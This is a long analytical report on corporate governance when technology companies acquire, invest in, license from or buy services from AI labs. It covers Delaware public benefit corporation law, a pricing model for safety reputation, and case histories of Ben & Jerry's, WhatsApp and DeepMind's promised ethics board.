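# Technology Companies' Purchases of AI Labs: Corporate Governance and the Role of Safety Reputation

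## How technology companies buy into AI labs, and where a safety reputation enters

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), develop AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training such models costs more than a young company can usually earn. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reports that in April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of a current model at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion within two years. Large technology companies have the money and the data centres, and they want the models for their own products. They get access in four ways: they buy a lab outright, take a minority stake in it, hire its staff and license its technology, or pay to use its models.

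The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they started their companies partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and some labs have built that aim into their legal structure. Who ends up in control does much to determine whether a reputation for safety changes what a buyer pays or what the buyer may do afterwards.

### Who controls a company

Shareholders own a corporation, but its board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves large decisions and negotiates any sale. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Delaware charters, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. Whoever holds more than half the votes can normally choose the whole board.

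A company's charter can separate voting power from ownership. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power. Holders of non-voting shares have a claim on the company's profits but no say in who sits on the board, so an investor can own a large part of a lab without controlling it. A charter can also give decisive votes to someone with little or no money at stake. Lawyers and reformers have used this to create mission guardians, which are people or bodies, not chosen by investors, with the power to put a company's mission above profit. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board. In ordinary start-ups, by contrast, venture investors usually insist on board seats and on preferred shares, which carry extra rights, as Fan and Nguyen explain in *Novel Corporate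 Governance Structures* (2025). As a group, these investors often hold most of the votes and can then press for a sale.

Directors' legal duties also limit how they may use their power. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they must seek to raise the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and may look after staff, customers or the public only as a means to that end. This duty is strictest in a change of control, a transaction that lets a different person or company decide who runs the firm. Under the doctrine named after the Revlon case, Delaware judges then ask whether the directors acted reasonably to get the best available price. A board that turned down the highest bidder only because the bidder seemed careless about safety would have a weak legal defense.

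The public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that Delaware created in 2013, loosens this rule. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen such companies that are publicly traded or about to be. For thirteen years, no court had ruled on what their directors owe shareholders when control changes hands.

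The first ruling, on July 29, 2026, concerned MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower ran short of cash, and two of its lenders, who already held about a quarter of its shares, offered new money on terms that would raise their holding to nearly 85%. They would convert old debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. They also obtained the right to name seven directors, a majority, and a veto over mergers, new debt and the hiring of managers. Other shareholders sued. Both sides accepted that control had changed, although nobody had bought MPower in the usual sense. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), the judge, Nathan Cook, held that the duty to get the best price does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, and he dismissed the case.

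Under the ruling, the board of a lab with this legal form may take a lower bid with better safety terms or refuse to sell, but it does not have to do either. The statute protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At MPower, holders of more than half the stock objected to the deal and never got a vote. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that the directors won because the plaintiffs attacked only the search for a better price, so nobody had to show that the board had weighed the students' interests. The form therefore protects directors who sell a mission-driven company about as well as it protects those who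 refuse to. Cook also left open whether courts might apply an adapted, stricter review in a future case.

### Four ways in

In a full purchase, the buyer acquires all the lab's shares, and with them its models, customers and pending lawsuits. It can replace the board the same day. Nobody at the lab can undo the purchase afterwards, but the buyer can sell or close the lab. Google bought the British lab DeepMind this way in 2014 for a reported sum above $500 million, and that team now builds Google's Gemini models. Amazon paid a reported $370 million in 2015 for Annapurna Labs, whose engineers design the custom chips in Amazon's data centres. Prices have since risen sharply. In August 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reportedly agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models (Nolan, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion,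 reports*, 2026). The year's largest technology purchases were much bigger, including Google's $32 billion acquisition of the security company Wiz (Whiting, *The 10 Biggest Tech M&A Deals In 2026 (So Far)*, 2026).

A minority stake is less than half of a company's ownership, with or without voting rights. The lab keeps its board, and the investor gets a share of any rise in value. By January 2025 Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. Press reports described both Anthropic holdings as non-voting. The investors also signed contracts with the labs, which can give them influence that non-voting shares do not. FTC staff, who obtained internal documents from all five companies, found that the labs had committed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Some investors had rights to consult with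 the lab or to be told of important decisions in advance, and several could use parts of its core technology. One agreement in effect barred a lab from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on the investor's cloud, which gave the investor some power over the timing of releases. An investor can leave by selling its shares, if it finds a buyer and the terms permit, but the lab usually cannot force it out. The cloud contracts have their own durations.

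Licence-and-hire deals are newer. The buyer hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company, so the start-up keeps its board, though sometimes the board has little left to oversee. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay the AI developer Poolside $6 billion for a licence to the software Poolside used to build its models, to offer jobs to 109 of its staff, and to invest $1 billion in the remaining company, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* (2026). A month earlier, Poolside's chief executive had said that fewer than 115 people worked on the model across engineering and research. The founders stayed and told investors that the deal was "not an acquisition". Such deals can also avoid merger control, the government review of whether a purchase or partnership harms competition. Depending on the licence's terms, either side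 could in principle let it lapse, but by then the buyer has already paid and the staff have already moved.

Under a supply contract, the buyer gets only the use of a model. Its software typically sends requests to the lab's servers, and it pays by volume. Snap built its chatbot on OpenAI's models this way, and DoorDash reached Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud. Each company keeps its own board. The contract sets how long the arrangement lasts and who may end it early, and either side can leave when it expires. Switching to a competitor may be expensive for a buyer that has built a product around one model's behavior, but it is less expensive than for an owner that has just spent tens of billions on a lab. Apple has so far preferred this type of contract.

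Real deals mix the forms. Nvidia's arrangement with Poolside combined a licence, a hiring round and a stake.

### What a safety reputation is, and what it can change

A lab's safety reputation is what customers, staff, investors and officials believe about how much the lab will give up to avoid harm. Actual safety is how unlikely the lab's models are to cause harm, given the tests and protections around them. Outsiders judge a lab by its accidents, the business it refuses, its research papers and its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and protections its models need before further training or release. They can see little of how closely the lab follows those rules when it is busy.

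Published research gives some idea of how a lab's safety reputation can differ from its actual safety, since reputation rests mostly on the work outsiders notice. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. None dealt with techniques to contain a model that may be working against its developer. The figures are more than two years old, and labs leave some safety work unpublished, so a lab may be safer or less safe than it appears.

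"Safety" also covers at least three things, which buyers and commentators often merge. Privacy is about who can see a user's data. Product safety is about harm to the person using the product, such as from dangerous medical advice or a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager. Catastrophic-risk safety is about harm on a very large scale, such as from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that acts outside its developer's control. Delaney and colleagues confine their study to large-scale misuse and accidents, so a lab could do well on their list while storing every conversation. These aims can conflict. A model that runs entirely on a customer's phone is good for privacy, but its developer cannot watch for misuse. If a phone maker known for privacy bought a lab known for catastrophic-risk work, it would be adding a different reputation to its own, and its customers might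 not notice the difference until something went wrong.

A safety reputation could affect a deal in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. One way is by attracting customers. A bank or hospital cannot test a model for everything, so it may pay extra for a supplier it trusts. Delaney and colleagues think a better safety reputation "will probably" bring a lab more customers and better recruits, and they cite surveys in which most people worry about AI. However, they did not measure sales or hiring, and worry in a survey is weak evidence of what people will pay for. Customers who do trust a lab may trust it because it is independent, and that trust may decline under a new owner.

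The case that a safety reputation helps with recruitment and retention looks stronger, though the best-known episode complicates it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to resign and move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. A buyer therefore has to take seriously the risk that almost all of a lab's staff will leave. But Fan and Nguyen report that the signatories rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety. Employees stay or leave out of loyalty to a leader or for money, as well as for a mission. Buyers try to keep them by contract. An earlier FTC study examined acquisitions by five large technology companies that were not reported in advance, and found that more than three quarters included clauses to stop founders and key employees from joining competitors. California, home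 to OpenAI and Anthropic, generally refuses to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees, so there they mainly restrain founders who sell their shares.

The benefit of regulators' goodwill is harder to establish. A lab that already meets a coming safety rule saves its buyer the cost of catching up, which is one reason Delaney and colleagues give for labs to do safety research. It is doubtful that officials would treat the buyer itself more gently, at least in merger control, where they assess effects on competition that a good safety record does not address.

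Legal liability can raise or lower the price. Someone who buys a whole company generally takes on its liabilities, including claims that nobody has yet brought. Careful testing should mean fewer claims, but a plaintiff or a consumer-protection agency can use specific public promises about safety against the company. An investor or a licensee leaves most of the liability with the lab.

A lab's usage rules also limit what a buyer may do with its models. Part of a cautious lab's reputation comes from refusing business, such as certain military or surveillance work. A customer under a supply contract must follow the lab's rules or negotiate an exception. A full owner can rewrite the rules, but may lose the reputation by doing so. If a buyer makes its money from uses the lab forbids, a strict lab could well be worth less to it than a laxer one of equal skill.

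### The most a buyer should pay

These effects fit into a simple sum. The highest sensible price for a full purchase is

**P = V + G − S − C − D**

where

- V is the lab's value alone, if it stays independent;
- G is the gain to the buyer's own products from owning the lab;
- S is the loss from staff who leave because of the purchase;
- C is the loss from customers who leave because of it;
- D is the cost of the duties the buyer inherits, such as lawsuits, contracts and safety commitments, so far as V does not already allow for them.

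The lab's owners will normally want at least V, since they keep that if they don't sell. A deal therefore makes sense only if G is larger than the sum of S, C and D. A safety reputation raises V because it attracts customers and staff. It also raises S and C if those people came for something the purchase takes away.

Suppose a safety reputation adds $20 billion to a lab's value, and $8 billion of that disappears when a large technology company buys the lab. All figures in this example are invented.

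| Invented figures, $ billion | Lab with the reputation | Same lab without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value alone (V) | 100 | 80 |
| Gain to buyer's products (G) | 15 | 15 |
| Loss from departing staff (S) | 6 | 2 |
| Loss from departing customers (C) | 5 | 1 |
| Inherited duties (D) | 2 | 2 |
| Highest sensible price (P) | 102 | 90 |
| Room for a deal (P − V) | 2 | 10 |

The buyer should be willing to pay $12 billion more for the lab with the reputation, but its owners want $20 billion more. This shrinks the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the owners would accept from $10 billion to $2 billion, so a reputation can make a lab harder to sell as well as more expensive.

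The option of a supply contract further lowers the price a buyer can justify. If the buyer could get $9 billion of the $15 billion gain by licensing the model, after paying the fees, then owning the lab adds only the other $6 billion. The highest sensible price for the lab with the reputation falls to $93 billion, below the $100 billion it is worth alone, so there is no deal. For the lab without the reputation, it falls to $81 billion, still just above the owners' $80 billion.

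None of these terms is easy to estimate, and S may be the hardest. Nvidia paid the chip designer Groq $20 billion for a technology licence and its top engineers, TNW reports, and by August 2026 investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion. The gap overstates what the engineers alone were worth, since the payment also covered technology, but it gives a rough idea of how much of a young company's value can leave with its team. G is uncertain in a different way, because it might include extra trust from the buyer's customers, if they think better of its products because a careful lab made the model inside.

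The buyer can also influence the losses. If it keeps the lab's board, usage rules or mission guardian in place, fewer people have a reason to leave, but the buyer has less freedom to steer the lab's work towards its own products, so G falls too. V is a firm minimum only for owners who care only about money. After the MPower ruling, the directors of a public benefit corporation may accept less than V from a bidder they trust with the mission, or reject more than V from one they don't.

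## Ben & Jerry's and WhatsApp after their sales

Buyers of companies with a mission often promise not to interfere with it. Unilever, a consumer-goods group, made that promise to the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and wrote it into the company's governing documents. Facebook made a looser promise to users of the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Neither acquired company developed AI, but customers valued both partly for their principles, and enough time has passed to check whether the promises were kept.

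### Unilever's bargain with Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it nearly as well known for progressive causes as for ice cream. Its share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, or about $326 million, while a group that included Cohen offered $38 a share. The founders later said that the law had forced the board to sell, but this is doubtful. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) explains that Vermont lets directors weigh the interests of staff, suppliers and the community, so the board could have refused.

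Ben & Jerry's board insisted that any buyer accept the company's social mission and an independent board to protect it. Jostein Solheim, a former Unilever executive who later ran Ben & Jerry's, said Unilever understood that abandoning the company's commitment to social justice would make the purchase less valuable. The principles were therefore part of what Unilever paid for, and an independent board could reassure customers who might otherwise have left.

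The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) reconstruct the agreement from its legal documents in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Unilever became the only shareholder, which would normally have let it pick every director. Instead, the parties made Ben & Jerry's a close corporation, a form in which Vermont lets shareholders limit the board's powers by agreement. The board kept only the powers listed in the agreement, and Unilever got the rest, including finance, operations and the choice of chief executive. Unilever had to consult a board committee about that choice but did not need its consent. Since the chief executive controlled all the other staff, the board had no staff to carry out its decisions.

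Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. The first of them came from the old board, and the independent directors elected their own successors. Unilever bound itself by contract to vote its shares for the people they picked. Nobody could remove an independent director unless a majority of the nine asked for it.

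These directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and decided where the company's charitable money went. Their most concrete power was over the brand, since a majority could block any licence or other use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. The social mission was vaguer. The documents listed eleven priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone for dairy cows, and allowed the mission to evolve in ways consistent with its history. Unilever gave $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and promised at least $1.1 million a year to charity for ten years.

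The two sides also made even weaker promises, to work "in good faith" on measures of social performance and to try to make those measures grow faster than sales. Van den Hoek points out that the agreement had no guidelines for resolving conflicts and no way to adapt the structure if the relationship changed.

### Two quiet decades and a public break

For about twenty years, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the directors' later account, they objected that the closure would betray the social mission, and Unilever backed down. Ben & Jerry's released flavors to support causes such as climate action. Many observers called the arrangement a success, but the directors considered suing Unilever more than once.

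Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever fell out openly over a licence. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s and sold it both there and in territory that Israel has held since 1967. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because sales in occupied Palestinian territory were inconsistent with its values. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they are, so Fried and Reiter think the brand could leave the settlements only by leaving the whole country.

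More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's main fund alone had held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, and class actions followed in Israel and the United States.

In June 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors by settling with Zinger. It transferred the business in Israel and the territories to him, along with the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He did not get the English trademarks, but he no longer depended on a licence renewal. The independent directors sued, and a federal judge denied them an injunction because the harm they feared was too speculative.

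The parties settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human-rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers, later at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The settlement led to new disputes. An arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first two choices, which both supported the boycott movement. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims.

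Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Its quarrel with Ben & Jerry's was probably not the only reason, since ice cream had earned less than half the profit margin of some of Unilever's other products.

As the split took effect, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A retroactive nine-year term limit disqualified Mittal and two colleagues, and the other three independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that only two directors remained, both with links to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum says the changes are "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", as quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation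 wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' second lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments, so it remains undecided whether Magnum could lawfully push them out.

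Magnum did not wait for the answer, and five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive conduct and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called the filing intimidation, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Greenfield had resigned in protest the year before. In December 2026 Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*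 (Brady, 2026).

### Too much power, or too little?

Fried and Reiter use this history to warn that mission guardians may serve society badly. The good of society is such an open-ended goal that nobody can design pay that makes guardians pursue it well, and investors cannot replace guardians who pursue it badly. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter accept that risk but argue that guardians may also do too much. Harm to investors alone would not prove failure, since guardians exist partly to give up profit for the mission. The arrangement clearly fails when guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

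Ben & Jerry's failed this test because its directors wanted to end sales of the ice cream in the West Bank, but a seller can now continue there indefinitely. The paper concludes that OpenAI also failed, since its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. It predicts that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. It also argues that guardians at one or two AI companies probably would not do society much good, because competitors without guardians would take the business they refused.

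The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. The paper finds only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It excludes Patagonia and Bosch because they have no such investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them want much the same as other shareholders. Anthropic's investors can end its trust by a supermajority vote, so only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not dismiss. Both had a crisis, but two cases cannot establish a failure rate. Ben & Jerry's had also gone two decades without an open conflict before its crisis, and its board had very different powers from OpenAI's, which controlled the whole business.

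The harm to investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value in July 2021. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the boycott news, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its failed £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer-health business. No one has separated the effects of these events from those of the boycott. The states' share sales were public and embarrassing, but they moved the shares to other investors and took no money from Unilever.

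The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is stronger, though it depends on what the mission was. They failed completely to stop sales in the West Bank, but they partly succeeded in keeping their own company from taking part, since Zinger now sells under Hebrew and Arabic marks as an independent owner. They also won money for Palestinian farmers and human-rights groups, although Unilever has since disputed or withheld some of it.

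The paper also argues that the boycott was outside the directors' powers, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and charity and had to be nonpartisan. But the mission statement in the company's articles includes eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", and the directors had an express veto over licences. Unilever itself at first acknowledged the board's right to make such decisions.

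Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers, but he does not say for which side. The analysis may still be right, and others can check the contracts it quotes. But its account of what happened in private relies heavily on Unilever's court filings, so its judgments of the directors' motives deserve less weight than its reading of the documents.

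Van den Hoek, writing in the *NYU Journal of Law & Business* in spring 2025, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the independent directors' hold on their seats was the part of the deal that worked. It lasted far longer than the promises of good faith and cooperation, which were too vague to enforce. The note's main lesson for founders is to keep formal control, and the Israeli sale showed the danger of a veto that its holder cannot enforce. Less than a year after the note appeared, Magnum removed the directors, whose seats had been the note's best example of a durable protection. The comparison with the vaguer promises still holds, because the seats survived for 25 years and the courts may yet restore them.

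Both readings fit the facts if the directors had enough power to start a dispute but not enough to win it. They could refuse a licence and speak to the press, which led to state sanctions against Unilever. But Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the subsidiary's assets, and could undo the decision within a year. The directors could not even control the wording of their own announcement, although Gioino quotes Fried as saying that they "could do whatever they wanted".

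Unilever's commitment to the independent board cost little for twenty years and then a great deal. A buyer can therefore learn little about the eventual cost of inherited duties, the D in the pricing formula, from a guardian's quiet early years. The costs also continued after Unilever sold Zinger the business. In March 2025, nearly three years after the sale, Unilever said that it or Ben & Jerry's was still on at least nine states' boycott lists.

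### WhatsApp's privacy promises

WhatsApp had no independent board. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and charged some users a dollar a year instead. In February 2014 Facebook, which earned nearly all its money from targeted advertising, agreed to buy the company for $19 billion in cash and shares. Koum told users on WhatsApp's blog that nothing would change for them. A month later he added that the company aimed to know as little about them as possible, and that he would not have agreed to the deal if it meant giving up those values. WhatsApp also promised in its privacy policy not to use people's data for advertising without their consent.

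Privacy groups asked the FTC to intervene. In April 2014 Jessica Rich, who led its consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Facebook and WhatsApp that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises after the sale. Breaking them could violate the federal ban on deceptive practices and perhaps also an earlier FTC order against Facebook. The letter did not forbid WhatsApp to change its policy, but the companies would need users' active consent to make materially different use of data they had already collected. For data they collected later, Rich recommended that they let users opt out or make clear that users could stop using the service.

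In August 2016, WhatsApp changed the policy and began sharing users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, partly to target advertisements better. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising, but WhatsApp would still share some data for other purposes, such as fighting spam. People who joined later could not opt out. Consumer groups complained to the FTC that an opt-out was not the active consent its letter had required, but the agency brought no case over the change. European data-protection authorities pressed harder, and in November 2016 Facebook paused the use of European users' data for advertising.

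The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017 for misleading it during the merger review. People often misremember the fine as a penalty for breaking the privacy promise. Facebook had said in 2014 that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users to Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found that this had been technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff had known it. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price, and the Commission let its approval of the merger stand.

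Acton told *Forbes* in 2018 that the founders' contracts entitled them to all their remaining shares at once if Facebook began to make money from WhatsApp without their consent. When he tried to use the clause in 2017, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring such plans. He left without contesting this and gave up shares worth about $850 million. Koum announced his departure in April 2018 after disagreements over user data and encryption, the *Washington Post* reported. WhatsApp began showing advertisements in one part of the app in June 2025.

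Message privacy improved under Facebook. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting all messages end to end, so neither company could read them, and Facebook has kept that protection. Outside experts could notice if the encryption were removed from the software, whereas the promise about phone numbers was only in a policy that the owner could rewrite.

### Votes, contracts and consumer law

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had votes they could use without a judge's approval. This let them surprise Unilever in 2021 and forced the company to find a way around them rather than ignore them. But a vote protects a mission only on matters within the board's powers, and only while the director who holds it stays on the board. An owner that can change the bylaws or sell the disputed asset can weaken that protection without outvoting the directors.

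A contractual promise is enforced only if someone has both the will and the legal right to enforce it, and a full purchase tends to leave no one with both. Unilever made its promises about the mission largely to Ben & Jerry's, a company that Unilever then owned. Castel's ruling kept the independent directors, who cared most about those promises, from suing in the company's name. He allowed them to bring the surviving claims over missed payments on their own behalf, but those claims come from the later settlement. Acton had a personal contractual right, but it was a right to money and would not have helped users. A founder who wants a safety promise to outlast a sale would do better to name an outside body that can sue, state exactly what the buyer must do, and bind later owners as well.

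Consumer law requires no negotiation with the buyer, so it covered WhatsApp's promises even though no user had signed a merger agreement. It is also the easiest of the three for an owner to escape. Only the FTC can sue under the federal ban on deceptive practices, and it may choose not to. A company can also usually change its promises for the future if it gives notice. A lab's safety framework has roughly the standing of WhatsApp's old privacy policy unless a law, a contract or the lab's charter also requires it. The framework may be weaker in one respect, because it mostly concerns models the lab has not yet built, while WhatsApp held years of data collected under its old promise, which gave the FTC a reason to demand consent.

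## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the promised ethics board

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, a few weeks before the WhatsApp sale, they asked for a body to oversee its work afterward. This was closer to the independent board at Ben & Jerry's than to the arrangement at WhatsApp, whose founders relied on the buyer's assurances and on clauses about their own shares. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. At the end of 2013 it had no major product on sale, but its researchers had shown a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Google and Facebook both wanted the team.

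### The sale and its conditions

The sale became public on January 26, 2014, without an official price. Reports put it between $400 million and $650 million, and The Guardian gave the figure as £400 million, about $660 million at the time.

Accounts of Facebook's part differ, but in one, Facebook ended its talks with DeepMind in 2013, before Google closed the deal. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2017 that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board to oversee DeepMind's future work. Tallinn was not privy to the negotiations and did not name the higher bidder. If he is right, DeepMind's owners gave up the difference between the two offers partly for this promise. The sellers' concern about safety changed the terms of the deal and probably lowered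 the price.

The founders also had ordinary reasons to sell. 9to5Google, summarizing a 2019 profile in *1843*, reports that DeepMind could have stayed independent but that Google offered computing power and cash. Research towards AGI needed a great deal of both and brought in little revenue. The founders were therefore asking for protection against a company they would soon depend on.

The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that DeepMind's founders had set a second condition besides the ethics board, a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. Neither company has published the wording of either condition, so outsiders can't tell whether the military ban was a contract clause or an understanding between the negotiators.

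### A board with no public members

Google did not mention the ethics board when it announced the purchase, and the public learned of it from a leak. For the next three years DeepMind refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed.

The board seems to have met in 2015 at the California headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. That December they were among the backers of a new lab, OpenAI, which Musk wanted as a counterweight to Google. It was hard for Google to keep sharing confidential plans with people who were funding a competitor, and no later meeting of the board is publicly known.

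A month after OpenAI's launch, The Guardian asked Hassabis about the board at a press conference. He said that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well", but that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson again stressed how long it took to bring outside experts up to date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board meant for long-term problems should be done well rather than quickly. This was a reasonable defense in 2017, when AGI looked distant, but it would have been more convincing if DeepMind had at least named the members, which would have done the company little harm.

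DeepMind's founders may also have obtained a stronger document. According to 9to5Google's summary, a person familiar with the deal told *1843* that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. It was supposed to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and to give the ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind created. TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes the board's right as ownership. An owner could license the technology or take it elsewhere, whereas a body that only controls its use might only be able to approve or refuse Google's proposals. Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot tell which description is right or what was supposed to happen if the board never began working.

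DeepMind was more open about its other ethics bodies, though none of them could do the promised board's job. In 2016 it set up a panel to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. The members, who included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, were publicly known and unpaid, and Suleyman said they would be free to speak publicly. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* recounts that Google disbanded the panel in 2019, after deciding to absorb DeepMind's health business. The "ethics and society" unit that DeepMind launched in October 2017 was a research group. Its task, according to IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), was to study the effects of new technologies on society, so its role was not to approve or block anything.

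### Project Mario

After the SpaceX meeting, the founders wanted more than a panel of advisers, so they tried to change who controlled the company, an effort known inside DeepMind as Project Mario. Sebastian Mallaby describes the effort in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis, and Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that it had ended. Mallaby says in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that Hassabis was not always attached to the Google deal.

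One proposal was a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company from 2015) and three from outside. Under simple majority voting, either company would have needed the support of two outside members to outvote the other. This would have been a large concession by Alphabet, which had full control of DeepMind and would have kept funding it with only a third of the votes. The plan also made the choice of outside members decisive, and the experience with Musk and Hoffman had shown how hard it was to find people who knew enough about AI to be useful and had no stake in a competing lab.

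In 2017 DeepMind's founders considered outside funding and a different legal form. Alphabet owned DeepMind, so investors could not buy into it unless Alphabet agreed to sell. Investors could have funded a new company instead, but it would have started without DeepMind's code or Google's data centers.

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) reports that the options for a new legal form included a partial spin-out and a structure that nonprofit groups use. British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders, so nobody can collect a dividend or sell a controlling stake. This suited the founders, who argued, according to Olson, that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. But Google told DeepMind that the idea made no sense after all the money Google had put in.

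In 2018 the founders took their case to Alphabet's board in a paper. The directors had the authority to agree, but because Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, they could give up control of a valuable subsidiary only if they believed this would serve shareholders in the long run. One could have argued, for example, that an independent DeepMind would keep researchers who might otherwise leave. But DeepMind's losses grew each year, reaching £477 million in 2019. Alphabet's best hope of a return was to use the technology in its own products, and the founders wanted the power to refuse some uses.

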